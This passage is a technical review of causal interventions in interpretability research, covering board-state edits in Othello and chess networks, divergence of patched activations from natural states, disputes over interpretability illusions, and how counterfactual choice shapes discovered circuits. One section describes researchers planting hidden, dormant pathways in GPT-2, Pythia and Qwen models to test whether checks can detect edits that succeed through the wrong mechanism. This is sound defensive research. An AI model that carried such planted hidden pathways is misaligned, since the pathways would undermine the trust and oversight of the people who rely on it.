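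A fixed push also doesn't easily explain why the edits work across many positions. Adding the same vector just before the output changes the scores by nearly the same amounts in every position, apart from rescaling. But which moves should become legal or illegal depends on the rest of the board. In the D3 game, turning D4 white makes F4 legal only because the disc between them, on E4, is black. Nanda and colleagues' low error over 1,000 positions therefore suggests that the network combines the edited disc with the others.

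In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) provide another check by training networks on two games at once. One variant has the same rules for legal moves as standard Othello but flips fewer discs. In another, players place discs next to their own, and trapped discs disappear. In both cases, a probe trained on one game could edit the other game's board nearly as well as that game's own probe.

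The second variant is the better evidence because the rules for legal moves differ. An edit that directly pushed the network towards certain moves could work in two games with the same rules, but it would get many moves wrong when the same change to a disc makes different moves legal. However, the edits covered all eight layers, and Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once.

They also located a small circuit that helps select which game's rules apply. They tested it on lists of moves that fit both standard Othello and the variant with fewer flips, measuring only the probability on next moves legal in one game but not the other. Moves legal only in standard Othello received 48% of that probability. Editing the circuit raised this share to 68% or cut it to 1%, depending on the direction of the edit. As a closer control than a random vector, they edited the next most influential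 attention head in the same layer, using a direction learned for that head, and the share did not change.

An edit can nevertheless succeed by writing something close to the network's output into the hidden state. Brodjian and colleagues also trained networks on Rayworld, a simulated world in which two discs drift across a plane and the network predicts the next one-dimensional image. Moving a disc always gave a valid state, yet edits based on probes for position failed, while the inverse map worked, with an index of 0.59. When they converted each layer's hidden state directly into an image, a rough version of the next frame had appeared by the third layer. They concluded that the inverse map succeeds by writing this partly finished image. In standard Othello, by contrast, the inverse map works only after layers 4 and 5, where the hidden state seems to hold a board from which later layers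 compute the moves.

Several further controls help to identify what an edit has written:

- **Write the original board back.** This should change nothing. In standard Othello, the inverse map passed this test only after layers 4 and 5, the same places where its edits worked.
- **Use similar real positions.** Brodjian and colleagues replaced the hidden state with the average from the ten training positions closest to the target. This failed in every Othello game, so the inverse map does more than recall nearby examples.
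- **Compare with a real game.** If the target is reachable, the network can also process a game that leads to it, and its predictions should match those after the edit.

An example from Davis and colleagues shows why the comparison with a real game is useful. After White moves a pawn to e4 and Black moves one to d5, they edited two black pawns in the network's hidden state so that the board matched the one after Black replies e5 instead. The network then gave 76% probability to moving White's d2 pawn, which is legal. But the network learned from human games, and human players most often move the g1 knight in that position. Running the network on the real e4 e5 opening would show whether the edit reproduces its usual preferences or only gives a legal move.

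The evidence favours general rules in standard Othello, but these rules may be local and fall short of a complete understanding of the board. Whether a move is legal depends on separate lines of discs. On the unreachable board with D4 white, F4 is legal because F4 is empty, E4 is black and D4 is white. That combination occurs in many real games, although the whole board never does. A network that checks each line separately could therefore handle most unreachable boards, because the lines it checks would be familiar.

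This would explain why reachability makes so little difference in standard Othello. It also fits the failures on the fixed checkerboard, where flipping a disc creates lines that never occur in training. A stricter test would sort target boards by whether each line through the edited disc occurs in training, not just by whether a game can reach the whole board.

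## Hidden states the network never produces on its own

Editing a hidden state to represent an impossible board deliberately creates a state the network would not normally produce. Activation patching can also create one unintentionally, even when both inputs are legal, because replacing part of the hidden state combines values from two different runs. Replacing a layer's whole state at every position would avoid this mixture, but the rest of the run would then be the same as the other input's run, so the experimenter would learn nothing about where in the layer the information is.

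### Mixing two natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that mixtures can leave the set of natural states. Suppose a hidden state has two activations, and the natural states for one class fill a disc of radius r. One state lies on the right edge of the disc, at (r, 0) from the centre, and another on the top edge, at (0, r). Copying the first activation of the right-hand state into the top one gives (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

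√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

Each value is natural, but the combination is well outside the disc. Not every pair causes this problem. For example, mixing two states near the centre gives a state that is still inside.

They also prove, more generally, that patching individual activations is safe for every pair of states only if the natural set contains every combination of the values its activations take. If such a set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. The rules of a game or language usually make variables depend on each other, so a network that represents those variables is unlikely to have a natural set containing every combination. For instance, the toy network whose two inputs always match has the natural states (0, 0) and (1, 1) but not (1, 0).

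### Three common methods

To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues compared natural and edited states for three methods:

- **Mean-difference edits** add the difference between the average activations under two conditions. They tested these on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in 100 contexts.
- **Sparse autoencoders** rebuild an activation from a few active features. The rebuilt version, which is never exact, replaces the original. This test used 2,000 activations from one layer of the same model.
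- **Boundless DAS** extends distributed alignment search. As *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes it, the method learns a rotation of the hidden state and also how many of the rotated coordinates to swap between runs. This test used 1,000 edited states from a 7-billion-parameter language model.

Grant and colleagues measured the gap between edited and natural states with the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, edited states were further from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other, even though such edits often change behaviour as intended. They stress that the result shows only that the divergence exists, not that conclusions from these methods are wrong.

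### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some unnatural changes can't affect the output. If the next layer multiplies the hidden state h by a weight matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 disappears:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

Such changes form the null space of W. For example, if a layer reads only the difference between two activations, adding 5 to both has no effect, however unusual the new values are. Grant and colleagues call this divergence harmless. They call divergence pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not, or if it causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts.

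They built a small network to show how a dormant pathway can produce the expected answer. It has four activations, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

- unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

Negative results become zero. The score is the sum of the three units, and a score above zero means class A. Each class has two natural states. A mean-difference edit adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which should turn B into A.

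| State | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

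Both edits give the expected answer, but the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude from the first edit that they had found what normally makes the network answer A.

Grant and colleagues confirm the diagnosis by moving the edited state to the nearest point between the two natural A states. That point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), has a score of zero, so the edit no longer works. This check is weaker than it looks because the network does not classify the point as A, even though it is the average of two A states. The second edit also fails when moved to the same point, although it worked through unit 1, which natural A states also use.

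An extended version of the network adds a third class, C, and an extra context value. In this version, the first edit also has a delayed effect. The edited state gives A when the context value is 0.7 and C when it is 0.8, while natural states give C only when it is above 1.25. Tests that use only low context values would miss this, and nobody can test every context.

### The harm depends on the claim

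A null-space change leaves a layer's output the same, so it doesn't undermine the claim that this output drives the answer. It can still invalidate a claim about what one activation contributes through one weight, because the individual terms of the sum change. An experimenter may also want to make such a change to check that the direction has no effect.

Grant and colleagues give another example, in which later layers use only the sign of a value. Suppose the value is usually near 10 in one context and near 3 in another. Putting a 3 in the first context creates an unnatural combination, but it doesn't undermine the claim that this direction controls the behaviour.

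Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that editing a model's factual knowledge, by contrast, is supposed to change the model, so the edit may legitimately use a dormant pathway. However, a successful edit does not show that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

### Training edits to stay close to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS. For each edited state ĥ, they collect natural states in which every variable already has the value it should have after the edit. The average of these is the target, t. The added loss is

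L = ½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The loss is lowest when the edited state equals the target.

In the Boundless DAS experiment, giving this term a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, replacing the usual loss with a version of this term cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Edits trained this way also transferred better to classes they had not been trained on. Across 30 training runs, the distance accounted for about 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes.

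Grant and colleagues warn that even a smaller divergence from natural states can activate a hidden pathway. Their target can also be a poor one because it is an average of natural states, which may not itself be natural, as their constructed network shows.

The method also needs natural states with the desired combination of values. These were scarce in the Boundless DAS dataset, so Grant and colleagues generated extra inputs to produce them. In a domain with strict rules, such inputs may not exist. For example, after one move in Othello, no game has D4 white and every other square unchanged, so the method has no states to average.

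### A working direction made of two useless ones

Makelov and colleagues describe how a patch along a single direction can mislead. The direction can combine two parts:

- a *disconnected* part, which differs between the two inputs but cannot affect the output
- a *dormant* part, which can affect the output but hardly differs between the inputs

Patching along either part alone does nothing. Patching along their sum uses the difference in the first part to switch on the second.

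Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. The signal normally travels through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is dormant. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch from x = 5 along the sum of h₁ and h₂, the patch sets h₁ + h₂ to 5 and leaves h₁ − h₂ at 1, so h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced h₃.

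They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person John gives something to, so the model should answer "Mary". They used DAS to search for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, first in a feed-forward block and then in the residual stream, the running total of every layer's output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, as a percentage of the original logit difference.

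| What the patch replaces | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 13.9% |

The block has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. In the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that a component does not affect three attention heads known to select the name, so it can still have some other effect.

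In the feed-forward block, the DAS direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block could contain two real signals that cancel, but they think this unlikely, partly because they found an even stronger direction after randomizing the block's weights.

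### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effects it describes are facts about how networks distribute information, and that natural activity will often vary partly along disconnected directions.

They apply the connected-part test to h₃, the direction in the copying network that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. The connected part of h₃ keeps only 20% of the effect, so patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test therefore seems to reject the correct direction.

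The 20% depends on how the connected part is scaled, though. It is shorter than the original direction, and Wu and colleagues patch with it at that reduced length, while Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length 1. Rescaled to length 1, the connected part of h₃ gives the full 5. The connected part of the misleading direction does too, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The test cannot distinguish h₃ from the misleading direction in this network under either convention. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the block has 768 outputs.

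Wu and colleagues also object that the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that measuring effects as a percentage of the logit difference can exaggerate small ones. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves while the behaviour stays the same. That criticism is fair, but GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on this task. A 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce those odds to roughly 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one direction in one block.

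Their third objection is that, in a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training could simply find a direction that makes the model output the other answer. The objection does not apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

The reply shows that a disconnected part alone does not discredit a direction. But it does not explain why replacing the whole feed-forward block has almost no effect, which remains the best reason to doubt the direction found there.

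### Maps flexible enough to find any algorithm

DAS looks for directions, so it uses a linear map from the hidden state to the variables of a proposed algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can take any reversible form. They prove that a perfect match then exists between any network and any algorithm, given five assumptions:

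1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs give the same hidden state in any layer.
3. Every output is obtainable from some state of each layer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, each input has its own hidden state, so a complex enough map can identify the input from that state, look up the algorithm's output for it and return a state that produces that output.

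The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. But Sutter and colleagues did learn some, using the same kind of sentences with two names and an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. In Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, edits made with a flexible map produced the algorithm's predicted answer 100% of the time. A small random network reached over 80% on a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal. These scores come from held-out examples, so the maps had not just memorised their training data.

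A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence unless researchers restrict the kind of map they use. With a linear map, only the fully trained Pythia model came close to a perfect match. Even linear maps can produce misleading successes, as when DAS made a model answer "dog" instead of "he". Running the same search on a randomly initialised network is a useful control, since any success there must come from the search.

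### Measuring the distance from natural states

Some researchers now check whether their edits push activations outside their natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measures the cosine similarity and relative length of edited and original activations in Gemma 3. The edits caused similar shifts at two neighbouring positions but changed the model's stated confidence mainly at one of them. Like a placebo direction test, this is evidence against general damage, but an edit could also activate a dormant pathway at just one position.

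Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, automates a stricter check. The software studies reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. It records activations from ordinary runs and calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ (how much they vary, separately and together). The distance of a patched activation a is then the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The states (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean. But the activations usually rise and fall together, so D is √(2/1.8) ≈ 1.05 for the first state and √(2/0.2) ≈ 3.16 for the second.

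The software flags a patch if D is above 2. It calls a flagged patch harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in reward between the two responses, and pernicious otherwise. The reliability score is 1 minus the share of components with pernicious patches, and a score below 0.7 triggers a warning. In a model with 64 components, the warning appears once 20 components have pernicious patches, when the score drops from 0.703 to 0.688.

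The first problem with these cutoffs is that D grows with the number of activations. If a single activation follows a bell curve, about 5% of its natural values have a D above 2. But for n activations, D² averages n, so in a model with 4,096 activations per state, a typical natural state has a D of about 64. A fixed cutoff of 2 would flag almost every state unless the software rescales the distance. It would be safer to set the cutoff using natural activations that were not used to estimate μ and Σ.

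The second problem is that the 10% rule cannot distinguish a dormant pathway from a genuine one, because experimenters also expect a large effect from a component that matters.

### Impossible states at a normal distance

Mean and covariance cannot capture every rule. Suppose a program has two independent truth values, `a` and `b`, and the line `c = a != b`, which makes `c` true when they differ. A network stores each of the three values in one activation, as 1 for true and −1 for false. If the four legal combinations are equally common, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and no two activations are correlated. The legal state (1, −1, 1) has D = √3. Flipping only `c` gives (1, −1, −1), which no run of the program can produce, but D is still √3. The state (0, 0, 0) represents no truth values, yet it has D = 0 and so looks the most natural by this measure.

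Measuring the distance to the nearest natural state would catch the flipped value here. To test how well such checks work in language models, researchers need edits whose mechanism they already know. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such edits by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways are inactive on all test prompts but can become active after an edit. If an edit gives the expected answer only while the pathways are present, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

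They also designed a check on the layers after the edit. It repeats the edited run but keeps each feed-forward unit in those layers within its range in natural runs with the same answer. If the preference for the answer shrinks, the edit depended on unnatural activity. A variant first moves each layer's activations closer to similar natural ones. The table shows the AUROC of four checks for detecting edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism in subject-verb agreement. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

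| Model and planted pathway | Nearest natural state | Mahalanobis | Later units kept in range | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, new units | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B, unusual combinations | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, new units | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-6.9B, unusual combinations | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The high scores for new units are almost guaranteed, because keeping those units in their natural range switches them off. The "unusual combinations" rows are the harder test, because the pathway there works through existing units whose values are each normal, as in the program with the flipped `c`. The variant helps in these cases but is unreliable elsewhere. It scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2 on a task about choosing "he" or "she".

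Searching for an edit makes the problem worse. On the pronoun task, when a pathway was visible in individual units, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mostly through planted pathways. Liu and Chen made these pathways strong and easy to trigger, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in ordinary models. But all the edits were in the residual stream, so restricting edits to it, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, is not enough to prevent the problem.

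In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on later units leaving their natural range. In unmodified Qwen, about 30% of successful agreement edits at the last token did when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These checks test one unit at a time, so they would miss any natural pathway that works through unusual combinations.

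## The same behaviour tested with different counterfactuals

Researchers can test how much a result depends on the counterfactual by studying the same behaviour in the same network with different counterfactuals and checking whether they find the same components. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of altering a prompt. One adds random noise to the numbers that represent each token, and the other replaces a token with a similar one, such as one name with another. The two methods sometimes identified different components. Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing tokens, because noise can put the network into states that no text produces.

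### Turning up the noise

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, also varied the strength of the noise, searching GPT-2 Small for circuits at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges (connections between components) in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2, and the edges that counted as important changed as the noise grew. Different components may carry small and large disturbances through a network, so Méloux and colleagues treat each strength as a different experimental question.

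Part of any disagreement between circuits found with different counterfactuals comes from the sample of prompts rather than the counterfactual. Redrawing the prompts at random from the same dataset and repeating the search produced circuits with an average Jaccard index of only 0.561 across three models and three tasks. One reason is that an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of the exact patching effect was often close to half the mean. When the effect was estimated from gradients, which is faster, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

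Low overlap between two counterfactuals therefore means little unless it is lower than the overlap between two prompt samples with the same counterfactual. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

### What replaces the rest of the network

An experimenter can also keep the prompts the same and change the values that replace the original activations. Méloux and colleagues did this in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, using either activations from the counterfactual run or average activations as replacements. The number of shared edges below is calculated from the circuit sizes and the Jaccard index.

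| Task | Edges, counterfactual values | Edges, average values | Edges in both | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a later year than the one in the prompt | 16 | 28 | 16 | 0.571 |
| Make a verb agree with its subject | 25 | 24 | 24 | 0.960 |
| Name the person who receives something | 7 | 6 (separate average at each position) | 2 | 0.182 |

The index of 0.571 makes the two circuits look more different than they are, because every edge in the smaller one is also in the larger one. The circuits in the last row do differ, but neither explains much. The circuits for the second and third tasks give a different answer from the full network on at least 69% of prompts.

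The score of a fixed circuit can also change with the values used to replace activations in the rest of the network. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library of many methods for finding and testing circuits. They ran six of the methods on GPT-2 Small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. They scored each circuit twice, once with counterfactual activations in the rest of the network and once with zeros. They also took 15 attention heads from the best-known published circuit for this task and checked how many of them each method recovered.

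| Method | Score with counterfactual values | Score with zeros | Known heads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |

The first three methods estimate patching effects from gradients. Their circuits all score 1.00 with counterfactual values, but between 0.22 and 0.88 with zeros. A low score with zeros may partly reflect the general damage that zeros can do.

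CD-T ranks first with zeros and fourth with counterfactual values. It searches without a counterfactual, and none of its top components are among the known heads. However, the 0% overlap exaggerates the disagreement, because twelve of its top 15 components are feed-forward blocks, which can't appear in a list of heads.

Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark fixes one counterfactual for each input, which avoids this problem when ranking methods. However, a method that does well on MIB might do worse with another counterfactual.

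### Four ways to break a repeat in a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Many proteins contain the same stretch twice, either exactly or with some letters changed by evolution. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how networks trained on protein sequences use these repeats. They hid a letter in one copy and had the network predict it, which it can do by finding the matching letter in the other copy. The main network, ESM-3, was right 99.8% of the time on random sequences with an exact repeat, 99.0% on natural proteins with an exact repeat and 79.0% on natural proteins with an approximate one.

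The counterfactual should show what the network does without the repeat. Pomerants and colleagues kept the copy containing the hidden letter unchanged and altered the other copy in four ways. Two of these ways use BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. The examples all start from the stretch KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG.

| Counterfactual | Example | What it keeps |
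|---|---|---|
| Most similar amino acid in every place | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA | rough chemistry of each place |
| Least similar amino acid in half the places | KLRHQDWPDGRWPALI | half of the letters |
| Same letters in a new order | QLFHYGARFLKLSAVG | overall composition |
| Mask symbol in every place | (16 mask symbols) | length only |

Any string of amino acid letters is well-formed, since proteins have no rules like those of chess, so a counterfactual sequence has to be judged by how typical it is. Replacing any one amino acid with a similar one is plausible, but replacing every one in a stretch changes more letters than in the study's approximate repeats, where at most half differ.

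All four edits made predictions much worse. As a control, Pomerants and colleagues made the same edits to an unrelated stretch at the same distance on the other side of the hidden letter, which harmed predictions far less. The network was therefore responding to the loss of the repeat, not just to a nearby disturbance.

They then searched for circuits with each counterfactual, adding components until faithfulness reached 85%. With similar amino acids, the circuits contained about 14% of the network's components for exact repeats and 17% for approximate ones. On approximate repeats, the other three counterfactuals gave larger circuits. On exact repeats, the least similar amino acids gave circuits of about the same size as similar ones did.

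The smallest circuits might have been small simply because the replacement amino acid was similar to the original. Such a replacement preserves much of the chemistry, so components that respond only to rough chemical properties would barely change between the runs, and the search could leave them out with almost no effect on the result.

Two further comparisons are evidence against this. The circuits from similar amino acids were largely contained in those from the other counterfactuals. They also stayed about as faithful when the researchers filled the rest of the network with activations from one of the other counterfactuals, such as the masked sequence. Masking removes the chemistry that similar amino acids preserve, so faithfulness should have dropped in that test if the missing components had mattered.

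Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of counterfactual affects how compact the circuit is more than which mechanism it contains. This seems fair at the level of whole components, but some of the overlap is nearly guaranteed because the circuits for approximate repeats include most of the network's feed-forward blocks.

Comparing individual neurons is a stricter test. A search with reordered letters recovered 83% of the neurons found by the search with similar amino acids. The neurons that respond to biological groupings, such as amino acids with similar chemistry, give the mechanism its biological interpretation, and the search recovered 74% of those. Some of the loss may not be due to the counterfactual, because redrawing the proteins also changes which neurons appear.

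### Circuits for rare and common words

The choice of clean inputs can matter as much as the counterfactual. Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose 75 circuits had different edges but were largely interchangeable, used prompts made of random words. Each prompt contains six words, then ten others, then the first five again, so the network should answer with the sixth. The counterfactual replaces the repeated five with random words that are about as common.

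In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, pairs of circuits found with words of similar frequency had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for pairs found with words of different frequency. Changing the word frequency therefore adds little to the disagreement that already comes from repeating the search with new prompts.

The next test used edges that appeared for only one frequency group. Adding these to the edges common to every group raised accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on the group they came from. If the edges found only for rare words handled only rare words, for example, they should have helped far less with common ones.

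This would be weak evidence if the method could never find a difference, so they built a test case with a known difference. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from a memorised table when given another. Separate tests confirmed that the two skills depended on different components. The index was 0.789 between circuits for the same skill and 0.211 between circuits for different skills. Edges specific to one skill did not help with the other.

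Two circuits can also look more similar when researchers describe them in less detail. The edges common to every frequency group reproduced the right answer in 12% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same components raised this to between 51% and 99%. The protein comparison counts whole components, so it would probably show more agreement than a comparison of edges even if the networks were equally consistent.

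### Circuits that fail on a close variant

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter but not the rule that gives the answer. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three language models and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a test as a failure if the circuit was less faithful on the other variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

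| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Say which object is in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Add two numbers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continue a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for prompts that ask about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts and 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. But the box task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly describe that task. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, every pair transferred in both directions. This agrees with the result of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who used a similar copying task.

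The two groups also judge failure by different standards. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, while circuits found with common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-word circuits being larger. By the standard of Rai and colleagues, the common-word circuits' result on rarer words might well count as a failure.

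Overlap did not predict transfer well. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. All three are higher than the 0.366 between frequency groups in Pythia-1.4B, where most edges did transfer. The models and search methods differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but no fixed overlap threshold distinguishes one shared mechanism from two separate ones.

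A circuit can also score high faithfulness on a varied set of prompts by combining separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task in Llama-3.1-8B and found a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found for each task separately scored only 0.12 and −0.17 when tested on the other task. The mixed circuit mostly joined these two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

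### Two circuits that share one edge

To see how these results fit together, suppose a network outputs 1 for a name and 0 for any other word. Component A is on for every name, and component B is on only for names with a capital letter. Component C takes A and B as inputs, is on if at least one of them is on, and sets the output.

One circuit runs from the input through A and C to the output, and another runs through B and C. Each has three edges. Of the five distinct edges, they share only the one from C to the output, so their Jaccard index is 0.2.

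A and B are both on for the clean input, "Mary", and off for the counterfactual, "table". If we keep the first circuit and give B its counterfactual value, A stays on, so C is on and the output is 1. Keeping the second circuit instead also gives an output of 1, so both circuits have a faithfulness of (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1.

An algorithm that removes one edge at a time could return either circuit. If it removes the route through A first, nothing changes because B is still there, but it then has to keep the route through B. Small differences between samples can determine which route it removes first, and this is how Bayat Makou and colleagues explain the many circuits they found.

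Now change the clean input to "mary". A is still on, but B is off.

| Circuit | Faithfulness, "Mary" and "table" | Faithfulness, "mary" and "table" |
|---|---|---|
| Through A | 1 | 1 |
| Through B | 1 | 0 |
| Through both | 1 | 1 |

The overlap is 0.2 throughout and reflects which route the algorithm happened to keep. The faithfulness scores show that either route is enough on the original pair, but only one generalises to the new pair. A researcher would call the circuits interchangeable given only the first column, but different mechanisms given only the second.

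### A contrast with the wrong format

With some counterfactuals, the search finds nothing useful at all. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, looked for features in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, that they could use to make its output less toxic or less sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user). Their method doesn't patch activations. It looks for pairs of features in successive layers that are active together and point in similar directions, then scores each pair by how much more often it appears in target prompts than in contrasting text:

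score = share of target prompts with the pair − share of contrasting texts with the pair

The method keeps the 30 pairs with the highest scores and uses them to build vectors that steer the model away from the behaviour. To test how sensitive the method is to the contrasting text, Saadatinia and colleagues changed only that text and kept the target prompts the same. The table shows the average reduction in the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1.

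| Contrasting text | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Original contrast | 0.167 | 0.070 |
| New sample of the same kind | 0.191 | 0.014 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.170 | 0 |
| General web text | 0.118 | 0 |

For toxicity, unrelated text worked reasonably well. With web text, the selected pairs had a Jaccard index of 0.07 with the original pairs, but the steering vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.60. Each vector averages many features, so different selections can produce a similar direction.

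For sycophancy, the target prompts are multiple-choice questions, and using unrelated Wikipedia articles as counterfactuals failed completely. Suppose one pair of features responds to the multiple-choice layout and is active in every target prompt, while another responds to agreement with the user and is active in 60% of them. Against articles in which neither pair is active, the layout pair scores 1.0 and the agreement pair 0.6, so the layout pair ranks first. Against other multiple-choice questions, the layout pair scores 0. If the agreement pair is active in 10% of those questions, it scores 0.5 and ranks first.

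A shared format may not be enough, though. A new sample of the same kind of text reduced sycophancy by only a fifth as much as the original sample did. Reshuffling the original prompts gave 0.073, so instability in the method alone does not explain the difference.

Most of these comparisons come from language and proteins. In the nearest board-game equivalents, Sandmann and colleagues got the same qualitative results with three ways of supplying a chess position's history, and the choice between reachable and unreachable Othello boards made little difference under the standard rules. In code, Abdelsalam and colleagues changed either the hint or the function, but only changing the function changes the correct output. A fuller comparison in these domains would need thousands of valid pairs of each kind, too many to check by hand.

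### Checking pairs automatically

CircuitKIT grades a dataset as green, yellow or red before anyone runs a search. Among other things, it checks whether both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens, the answer is a single token, any pairs are duplicates, the model is right often enough, and the model's scores for the two answers differ enough to measure. By default, it drops pairs of unequal length because their positions would not line up.

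The library can also generate counterfactuals by replacing a person or place with another of the same type, replacing a word with another of the same part of speech, or swapping who does what to whom. Researchers can then check the new pairs for length, whether the answer changed as intended, and how much the meaning changed, which the library measures using a numerical representation of each sentence.

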